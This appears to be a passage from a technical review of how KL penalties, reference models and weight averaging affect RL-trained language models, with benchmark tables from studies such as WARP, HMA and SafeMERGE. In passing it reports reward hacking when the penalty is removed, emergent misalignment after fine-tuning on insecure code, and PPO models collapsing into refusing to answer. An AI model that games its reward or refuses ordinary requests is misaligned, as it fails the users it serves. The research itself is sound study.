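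An older way of applying the penalty did far worse, reaching only 10.6% accuracy with a moving reference. It penalizes each token for all the divergence that comes later in the answer, which could add a lot of noise to a long chain of reasoning. Two experiments that both use a KL penalty can therefore have very different effects on the model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify a further flaw in GRPO's penalty in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. When training makes several updates from one batch, the answers come from a slightly older policy, so each answer should be weighted by how much its probability has changed. GRPO applies this weighting to the reward but not to the penalty.

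They corrected the penalty, regularly reset the reference model to the current policy, and compared four versions of the resulting method with DAPO, which has no penalty. DAPO's best scores during training were 57.4% on AIME 2024 and 47.4% on AIME 2025. The new versions scored between 52.6% and 61.8% on AIME 2024 and between 48.7% and 52.1% on AIME 2025. Most of them beat DAPO, but they also limited updates differently and used different loss functions, so the penalty may not explain the higher scores.

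### Averaging two models' predictions

Another alternative removes the penalty and builds the reference into the policy. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, average the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

z_mix = (1 − α) z_θ + α z_ref

The probabilities of the blend are then proportional to π_θ^(1−α) π_ref^α, so a token is likely only if both models give it reasonable probability. If the trained model gives token A 90% and token B 10%, and the reference gives A 1% and B 99%, an equal blend gives B about 77%. During training, answers are sampled from the blend, but only the trained model is updated.

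Gan and Zhu tested this on Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. Compared with GRPO at β = 0.01, the blend improved accuracy by 7% to 15% on MATH and by 2% to 5% on MMLU and cn_k12, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter blend also beat GRPO with no KL penalty.

However, an answer counted as correct only if it was also in the required format. The next table separates format from correctness, using 200 problems from each test. Each cell gives the share of answers in the right format, followed by the share that were also correct.

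| Test and model size | Reference alone | Trained model alone | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5 billion | 91.0% / 39.5% | 63.0% / 53.0% | 92.0% / 67.5% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 96.5% / 68.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% | 96.5% / 89.0% |
| cn_k12, 1.5 billion | 81.5% / 27.5% | 28.5% / 21.0% | 70.5% / 43.0% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 100% / 64.0% | 98.5% / 71.0% | 99.5% / 68.0% |

Adding the reference model raised the score by 14.5 or 22 points where the trained model often got the format wrong. Where the trained model already got the format right, adding the reference raised the MATH score by half a point and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. We would expect this pattern if the reference mainly supplied the format. The comparison is somewhat biased against the trained model, because it was trained as half of a blend, which put less pressure on it to learn the format by itself.

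The same explanation fits a test that involved no reinforcement learning. The original 1.5-billion-parameter chat model scored 0% on cn_k12 because it never used the required format, and the fine-tuned reference scored 39.8%. An equal blend of the two scored 55.6%, so the original model evidently had more mathematical ability than its score indicated.

Gan and Zhu also trained on cn_k12 with the original chat model as the reference instead of the fine-tuned one. This blend started much lower and never quite caught up with the one that used the fine-tuned reference. They attribute the difference to the fine-tuned model's knowledge of the format. Their comparison with GRPO has a further complication, because GRPO started from the fine-tuned model while the trainable half of the blend started from the original one.

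### Skills outside the training task

A constraint could also help by preserving skills outside the task the model is training for. *RL's Razor* is the most direct study of how forgetting such skills relates to KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without an explicit KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

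Each method has a trade-off between learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results at each level of new skill. As the new skill improved, old skills stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most severely in mathematics.

To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could run to completion. They trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could get a perfect score in many ways.

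This made it possible to calculate ideal training labels, called the oracle. Of all the perfectly accurate ways to label the digits, the oracle is the closest to the network's existing behaviour. Suppose the network sees a 4 and answers "4" half the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd number otherwise. The oracle drops the odd answers and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle's labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this setting, forgetting depended on how far the network ended up from its starting point, regardless of the training method.

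The close fit between KL divergence and forgetting that Lambert reports (R² = 0.96) comes from this small experiment. The divergence was KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task alone. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. For the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates. They had no oracle for the language models, so the evidence there is correlational.

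*Retaining by Doing* confirms the main contrast but finds a looser connection with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues trained their models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks.

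Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or about 0.27 when squared for comparison with the 0.71 above. One Llama model had a divergence of 61 after supervised fine-tuning on instructions and lost 26 points on other tasks. After GRPO on Countdown, the same model had a divergence of 71 and lost nothing. Pooling the tasks may understate the relationship, because divergences were far larger on Countdown than elsewhere. But even within a single task, a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When this model was trained on general knowledge with each of two supervised methods, the version with the larger divergence forgot less.

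Chen and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's explicit penalty was responsible for the retained skills. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, with the same exception of Llama models trained on instructions. They trace the benefit to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current policy. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Training on its own answers seems to keep a model close enough to its starting point without a penalty, although in their simulations reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

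The researchers did not choose any of these reference models for safety. NVIDIA and Skywork used a model that could reason, and Gan and Zhu used one that had learned an answer format. The largest gain in the search-engine experiments came with a reference that began as a pre-trained base model with no alignment training. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting, but they treated them as tests of skills that a model might lose.

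## Experiments that average a trained model with its starting point

A developer can also train a model freely, then move it back toward its starting point by averaging its parameters with those of the original model. The averaging needs no training. In several experiments, the averaged model outperformed both of the models it combined. Regularization and differences between the two models can explain most of these gains, and in two of the main studies the original model was the less aligned one.

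### Why a blend of two networks can work

Averaging the parameters of two networks can fail even when both do the same job, because their hidden units may be in a different order. In an invented example, a tiny network has two inputs and two hidden units. Unit 1 passes on the first input if it is positive, unit 2 does the same for the second input, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it always gives the same output as the first. If the two networks are averaged, each unit's effect on the output is the mean of 1 and −1, so the output is always zero.

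Networks trained separately from scratch can't simply be averaged, and attempts to fix this by reordering their units have had only moderate success. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are different, because fine-tuning leaves their parameters close together. Performance usually stays high all along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, extend the definition to several rewards:

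R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

Here θ_i is the list of parameters of model i, λ_i is that model's share of the blend, and R_k is any of the rewards. If two models score 60 and 70, an equal blend must score at least 65. Linear mode connectivity therefore makes averaging safe to try, but it doesn't guarantee that a blend will score higher than both original models.

One reason for the property is that small changes to a network's parameters change its outputs almost in proportion. Blending two models' parameters then has nearly the same effect as blending their outputs. Gan and Zhu blended the outputs directly. Rame and colleagues found that this worked somewhat better than blending parameters for captioning images, but it requires running both models. They also point out that linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding, proven only in simplified cases.

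The same approximation connects averaging to the KL penalty. Suppose training has reached the best policy for a penalty of strength β, so that π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If we blend the logarithms of the two models' probabilities and give the trained model a share α, we get

π_α(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−α) π(y)^α ∝ π₀(y) exp(α r(y)/β)

This is the best policy for a penalty of β/α, so averaging acts like a stronger penalty applied after training. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy trained at β = 0.2 mostly gave the exploit and had a true value of 0.17, while the reference model scored 0.30. Blending the two at α = 0.4 would produce the β = 0.5 policy, which has a true value of 0.64. The example includes no link between safety and competence, so regularization alone can make a blend better than both of the models it combines.

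### Image classifiers

The averaging methods now used on language models come from work on image classifiers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, starts from CLIP, a model that can sort images into categories without training on the task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, makes it better at ImageNet but can make it less reliable on other kinds of image. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned model with the original, a method they called WiSE-FT.

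On test sets that differ from ImageNet, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods and 1 to 9 points more accurate than the original CLIP. With another model, BASIC-L, averaging added 0.4 points on ImageNet and 2 to 11 points on the other test sets. In both cases, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and as the original model on the other test sets. None of these models had been aligned to human preferences, so averaging can produce such gains without an aligned reference.

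*Model soups* (2022), also led by Wortsman, averages several models fine-tuned from the same start. The average was often better than the model with the best validation score, which is the one a developer would normally keep, and it takes no more compute to run.

### Averaging after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison between averaging and other ways of reducing the tax. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that needed little compute to train and had public pre-training data. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then ran RLHF with the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. In each round, they generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts with the model, then trained it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

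Lin and colleagues measured the tax relative to the fine-tuned checkpoint. As the reward rose during RLHF, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Scores on common-sense and science questions rose at first and then fell, so the tax on those tests was negative after a short run and positive after a long one.

The other methods included early stopping, penalizing changes to the parameters, penalizing changes to the outputs, and low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the parameters can change. All of them reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them.

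Mixing pre-training text into RLHF, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. They suggest this was still too small a sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data to cover every ability.

They compared averaging with KL penalties in separate PPO runs. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The approximation above wouldn't predict such a large advantage, since it treats averaging as equivalent to a stronger penalty. This may be because the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in RLHF, while averaging also affects how the model handles other tasks, such as translation or reading tests.

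In the PPO runs, the penalty also helped by keeping training stable. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. But below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and began refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence, so even the proxy reward was higher with a stronger penalty. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern in more than 20 runs.

### Variety of features and the lowest layers

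To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified classifier. Each parent relies on n features, such as an animal's shape or the texture of its coat, and the parents have n_o of these in common. Each feature is weak and fails with probability p. If both parents do the same task, the accuracy of each is

F((1 − p)√n)

and the accuracy of their average is

F(√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o))

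where F is a function that increases with the quantity in brackets. When p is 0.5 and n is 20, that quantity is 2.24 for each parent. For the average, it is also 2.24 if the parents use exactly the same features, but 2.58 if they have half of them in common and 3.16 if they have none. The last figure is what a single model with 40 features would have. Different features seldom all fail together, so a model that uses more of them makes fewer mistakes. If the parents do unrelated tasks, each one's features are useless for the other's task and the gain disappears.

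Ordinary language tasks and alignment probably have most in common in a network's lowest layers, which handle basic properties of words, so averaging should help most there. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into lower, middle and upper parts. They averaged one part at a time with the starting model and left the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging only the lowest eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The same happened in models trained with PPO and with direct preference optimization.

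This is the study's clearest negative tax, measured against the model that RLHF produced. It also supports a weak form of shared structure, because in the theory the gain comes from features useful for both kinds of task. But a better representation of words would help with almost anything a language model does. The restored layers also came from a model that had not yet trained on the harmlessness data, so harmlessness training can't have made them useful.

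The theory may not fully explain the gain, either. A model and its starting point probably share most of their features, in which case the formula predicts only a small improvement. Young's geometric account also fits the success of averaging, but only after the fact.

Because the layers behaved differently, Lin and colleagues developed heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which divides the network into three parts and gives each its own mixing share. The method keeps the average share fixed and chooses the three shares that make the blend most likely to reproduce high-reward answers from the RLHF model. HMA gave a better trade-off than using the same share for every layer. Using six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the additional adjustable shares let the blend overfit the reward.

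They also applied HMA to two released chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 picked the model's answer over GPT-4's own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
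| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but the gains of 0.1 points in common sense and 0.2 in win rate could easily be chance. The reading gains of about 1.4 points are more substantial. All these comparisons are with the finished chat models, so they show that averaging improved on unconstrained training. They don't show that alignment made the models more capable than they were before it, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that HMA has not fully eliminated the alignment tax.

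It is also unclear how close these blends were to their starting points. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, that blend is 80% starting model and 20% RLHF model. It would be surprising if so small a share of the RLHF model preserved all its reward, so the experiments may have used 80% RLHF model and 20% starting model instead.

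### WARP

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged models at three points in RLHF and then repeated the whole procedure. They trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to be a better conversational assistant.

WARP begins with a moving anchor like Zhang and Ba's, a running average of the policy's parameters. The original model's share of this average halves about every 69 steps, ten times as fast as in Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiments. Ramé and colleagues compared the moving anchor with a fixed anchor and with no penalty. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and −0.46 when β was 0.01. The moving anchor reached higher rewards.

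The next stage merges two policies. Both start from the same model and train on the same prompts, but in a different order. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that training made to each policy's parameters, and Ω the angle between them. Spherical interpolation combines the changes as

δ = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] δ₂

The angle between the two changes was close to 90°. If each change has a length of 1, an ordinary average of two perpendicular changes has a length of only 0.71, which leaves the merged model nearly a third closer to its starting point than either parent. Spherical interpolation keeps the length at 1. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either parent, with a slightly larger KL divergence from the starting model.

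WARP then averages the merged policy with the starting model to bring it closer to that model. Ramé and colleagues usually gave the merged policy a weight, η, of 0.3. Averaging reduces the divergence from the starting model faster than it reduces the reward. For small changes, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of η, so at 0.3 only about 9% would remain. At the same divergence, the averaged models had higher rewards than the policies had at any point during training. The averaged model becomes the starting model for the next round. Over five rounds, the combination of reward and divergence steadily improved, though the later gains were smaller.

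A higher reward doesn't prove that the answers are better. Ramé and colleagues couldn't check with a stronger reward model, because they had already used the largest one available for training, so they also ran standard benchmarks on the model from the third round.

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
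| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These are among the largest gains reported for averaging, but the baseline, Gemma 7B 1.1, is a weak control. It is a separate release from Google and could differ from WARP in training data, reward model and length of training as well as in averaging. A fairer baseline would be the policy that Ramé and colleagues trained with the moving anchor but without merging. They included that policy only in a preference comparison, where an answer scores 1.5 if it is much better than a rival model's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better, and below zero if worse.

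| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor, no merging | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The unmerged policy did about as well as Gemma 7B 1.1, and one round of WARP improved on it by 0.05 to 0.07. That is equivalent to turning a tie into a slightly better answer on 10% to 14% of prompts. Three rounds raised the advantage to between 0.08 and 0.11.

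Some of this may be due to extra training. The first three rounds each trained two policies, for 9,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps per policy, a total of 46,000 steps. If the unmerged policy trained for the usual 9,000 steps, WARP had about five times as much training. Ramé and colleagues consider it an advantage that WARP can turn extra computing into a better model. But they would need to give an unmerged policy the same amount of training and run it on the same benchmarks to find out how much the averaging contributes.

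### Models trained on different rewards

The models averaged in *Rewarded soups* differ more than those in WARP, because each one trains on its own reward. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarize news stories, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. Averaging the two models in different proportions produced a range of trade-offs between the two rewards. The usual alternative is to train a new model for every weighting of the rewards. This gave slightly better results than averaging on news stories and slightly worse ones on Reddit posts, but averaging needed only two training runs.

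One of their experiments with an image generator comes closer to showing a negative tax than a useful compromise between two goals does. They trained one version on a reward model called ava, which judges how an image looks, and another on a reward model called cafe, which had learned from photographs and manga. The cafe version scored poorly on ava. Yet when they blended 10% or 20% of it into the ava version, the result scored higher than the ava version alone on both reward models.

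Here, adding a parent that scored worse on a measure improved the blend on that same measure. Neither parent had any safety training, so the most natural explanation is that they had learned different useful things. The gain could also be partly luck, because Rame and colleagues tried a range of proportions and only these two improved the ava score.

They found a similar effect with image captions. They trained each model on a different automatic measure of quality, then blended the models. On measures that none of the models had trained on, the blends consistently beat the models they combined. An average of five such models also beat their common starting point on four of the five measures used in training. The exception was the measure that the starting model had already been trained to maximize.

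### Back towards the pre-trained model

Most of the language-model blends above used an instruction-tuned model as the starting point. But Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged released chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their pre-trained versions, so the reference model in these blends had no alignment training.

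They tested calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when a model's answers are grouped by confidence. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. Instruction tuning made calibration much worse in every model they tested. On GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

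The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxicity.

| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | MATH, hardest problems | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pre-trained model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
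| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 43.0% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 55.1% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (chat model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the equal blend was more accurate than both parents and much better calibrated than the chat model. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3 27B, where an equal blend scored 51.9% and its parents scored 49.4% and 47.8%. Better calibration doesn't explain the extra accuracy, because making a model less confident doesn't change which answer it ranks highest.

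The gains depend heavily on the kind of test. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and the models saw five worked examples before each question, so the blend's advantage there probably does not come from the format. On MATH and IFEval, where the models had to write out their answers, the equal blend did far worse than the chat model. Even a 10% share of the pre-trained model lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.0% to 35.8% on MATH and from 71.4% to 56.8% on IFEval. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would think blending had improved a model that users might well find less capable.

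Hu and colleagues report that averaging becomes more effective as models grow. In the Gemma family, the best blend beat the chat model on MMLU-Pro by less than 1 point at 4 billion parameters and by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion. The Qwen results don't fit this trend. The largest gain there was about 5 points at 3 billion parameters, compared with less than 3 at 7 billion.

The safety results matter most for the alignment tax. When the pre-trained model made up only 10% of the Gemma blend, the score on ToxiGen, a safety benchmark, fell from 86.4 to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way back to the pre-trained model's score. The score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, barely moved. If safety and competence depended on the same features, we would expect them to decline together.

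The ToxiGen scores may exaggerate the loss. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pre-trained model to the equal blend, although its other abilities change a lot over that range. A score this steady could mean that the models respond the same way to nearly every item. A direct test of whether the blends still refuse harmful requests would be more informative.

Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge, using a set of questions called WMDP. Every Gemma blend scored slightly higher than both models it was made from (57.2% to 58.8%, compared with 56.2% and 56.4%), though they describe the scores as stable. Whatever makes these blends better at MMLU-Pro may therefore also make them slightly better at dangerous subjects. Hu and colleagues argue that no blend is less safe than the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. Their Qwen results don't quite support this, because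 all the blends scored 1 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen.

Canale's definition compares capability at a fixed level of safety, so we can't count the equal blend's gain on MMLU-Pro as a negative alignment tax, because the blend is no safer than the pre-trained model on ToxiGen. It is still useful for some purposes. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the answers that groups of people give to surveys and experiments, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the chat model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses the same kind of blend as a baseline for a training method that aims to improve reasoning and calibration together.

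### Does one parent have to be aligned?

The image-classifier results show that averaging two models can improve performance even when neither is aligned. In the language-model studies, the reference was usually the less aligned of the two. Lin and colleagues averaged an RLHF model with a checkpoint from before its harmlessness training, and Hu and colleagues averaged chat models with pre-trained ones, so the gains in both studies came from moving partly away from the aligned model.

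An aligned reference could still produce a larger gain than an unaligned one. An experimenter could check this with the reference-swap test by averaging each trained model with its own starting point instead of using a KL penalty.

Variety between the parents is a better-supported explanation, and WARP's merging stage helps separate its effect from that of regularization. Spherical interpolation leaves the merged policy about as far from the starting model as its parents were, so the increase in reward must come from combining the two policies, not from moving closer to the reference. Those policies differed only in the order of their prompts, which suggests that parents don't need different goals or training data. However, the increase was in the proxy reward, and the preference scores don't separate this stage's effect from that of the other stages.

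The models being averaged also can't differ too much. They need to come from the same pre-trained model, and even then the average can perform poorly, as Qwen's losses on MATH show. Extrapolating past the trained model fails as well. When Hu and colleagues doubled the change that instruction tuning had made to Gemma 3 12B, its score fell from 77% to 10% on IFEval and from 56% to less than 1% on the hardest MATH problems.

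## Experiments that hold later fine-tuning close to a safety-trained model

Companies often let customers fine-tune safety-trained models for new tasks, which can erode the safety training even when the new data are harmless. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Several defences keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, so the reference in these experiments is a safety-trained model. With these defences, accuracy on the new task often rose by a point or two, but a KL penalty stopped one model from learning some harmless tasks at all.

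### A KL penalty during fine-tuning

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* adds a KL penalty of strength λ to the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the original chat model as the reference. The penalty is computed only on the fine-tuning data.

The researchers first trained the model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, one subject at a time. They then asked it unrelated questions, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Without the penalty, between 4% and 26% of answers were misaligned, depending on the subject. With λ at 0.1, the range was 0.4% to 2.2%.

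They tested learning on separate, harmless tasks. One was simplifying arithmetic expressions, sometimes with the symbols redefined so that, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. Another was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, usual symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
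| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| − and ÷ swapped as well | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four meanings rotated | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics (reinforcement learning) | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

The last row is for a 3-billion-parameter model and averages three runs. The other figures come from single runs.

The penalty helped most where the task was closest to what the model already did. With the usual symbols, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while the constrained model gained 7. That is a negative tax relative to both the starting model and unconstrained training. The Faroese gain is smaller, but five unconstrained runs had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. In school mathematics, the 3-point loss is about as large as the variation between runs. A penalty ten times as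 strong cut accuracy there to 61.3%, lower than before training.

With swapped symbols, the constrained model learned nothing, which the penalty alone does not seem to explain. Suppose the original model is choosing between two symbols and gives the one that is correct under the new rules a probability of 0.0001. With λ at 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that symbol a probability of about 0.89. The penalty should therefore have made learning harder without preventing it. The model trained for only one pass through the data, so a longer run might have gone better. The result may also depend on how the code scales the penalty.

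A weaker penalty would restrict learning less but would also give less protection. When the model was trained on bad legal advice, a λ of 0.01 reduced misaligned answers only from 25.3% to 23.5%. The researchers did not report the arithmetic results at weaker settings, so we don't know whether any value of λ both protects the model and lets it learn the swapped symbols.

Their preferred defence avoids this problem. They mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than the aligned model did. This protected at least as well as the KL penalty, and accuracy with swapped symbols was between 32% and 39%. On Faroese it scored 40.3%, slightly less than unconstrained training. If the KL penalty had raised the Faroese score by preserving safety, we might expect this defence to raise it too. But they did not measure the safety of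 the models they trained on Faroese, so the two defences may have preserved different amounts of it.

### Merging back towards the aligned model

Weight averaging can also restore safety after fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this with three chat models and four tasks in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They chose how much weight to give each model based on the merged model's score on held-out task examples, and averaged results over three runs.

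The table covers the two tasks scored for correctness, a set of reasoning problems and HumanEval. Dropout is an ordinary regularization method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and uses no reference model. The last column gives the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, before and after merging.

| Task and model | Original | Fine-tuned | With dropout | Merged | Harmful answers |
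|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 4.3% → 0.6% |
| Reasoning, Gemma 2 2B | 29.0% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 40.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 2.4% → 1.0% |
| Programming, Llama 3 8B | 71.6% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 2.3% → 0.7% |
| Programming, Gemma 2 2B | 52.0% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 2.8% → 1.7% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 88.1% | 87.7% | 89.4% | 0.6% → 0.3% |

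Merging raised all six scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points and made every model safer. These results are among the clearest cases of a negative alignment tax with a safety-trained reference, because the merged models beat both the originals and the unconstrained versions.

The other two tasks were medical advice and using software tools, scored by how closely an answer resembled a reference text. Merging raised three of these six scores and lowered three. It had its largest effect on safety on these tasks, cutting the share of Llama's answers that were harmful after medical training from 30.1% to 0.3%.

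Dropout scored higher than merging in six of the twelve combinations of task and model, but it preserved safety far less reliably. Llama gave harmful answers to 16.8% of the requests after reasoning training with dropout, compared with 0.6% after merging. So a model can get similar gains in accuracy without a reference model, but the gains in safety seem to depend on returning to the aligned model.

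Farn and colleagues also tried weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small update to add to them. Shrinking this update moves the model back towards its aligned starting point, so weight decay could have been a mild version of the same constraint. At their settings, it would have shrunk the update by no more than about 5%. Yet with weight decay, the share of harmful answers Llama gave after reasoning training rose from 4.3% to 15.4%. Such a small change is unlikely to have caused this directly, so the safety scores may vary a lot between runs, or the models may have trained for different lengths of time.

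### Merging only some layers

A second study reports that merging the whole model lowers accuracy. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They compared Farn and colleagues' method with their own, which merges only selected layers.

Their method needs a second, safe model, which they made by fine-tuning the original chat model on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. For each layer, they checked how closely the update from fine-tuning on the new task matched the difference between the chat model and its unaligned base version. Where the match was poor, they blended in the safe model's update for that layer, usually at a weight of 20% or 30%. This changed about half the layers that fine-tuning had updated.

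The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the share of harmful answers on a safety test called DirectHarm, before and after selective merging.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | Selective merge | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7% | 27.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 27.8% → 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 78.5% | 28.3% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 72.9% | 25.3% → 8.2% |
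| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 78.4% | 22.1% → 10.1% |

Whole-model merging lowered accuracy in all four models, and in Qwen2.5 it undid half of what the model had learned. This seems to contradict Farn and colleagues, but the two studies may have merged the models differently. In Farn and colleagues' formula, the two models' shares add up to 1. The formula Djuhera and colleagues give for whole-model merging keeps all of the fine-tuned model and adds half of the aligned one, for a total of 1.5. In tests of their own method, shares adding up to 1 generally worked better.

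Selective merging raised GSM8K accuracy in three of the four models. On PubMedQA, it changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.7 points. Djuhera and colleagues chose the merging settings using the same test questions on which they reported the results, which could produce small gains by itself. As a check, they chose the setting for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K using a fifth of the questions and got nearly the same value.

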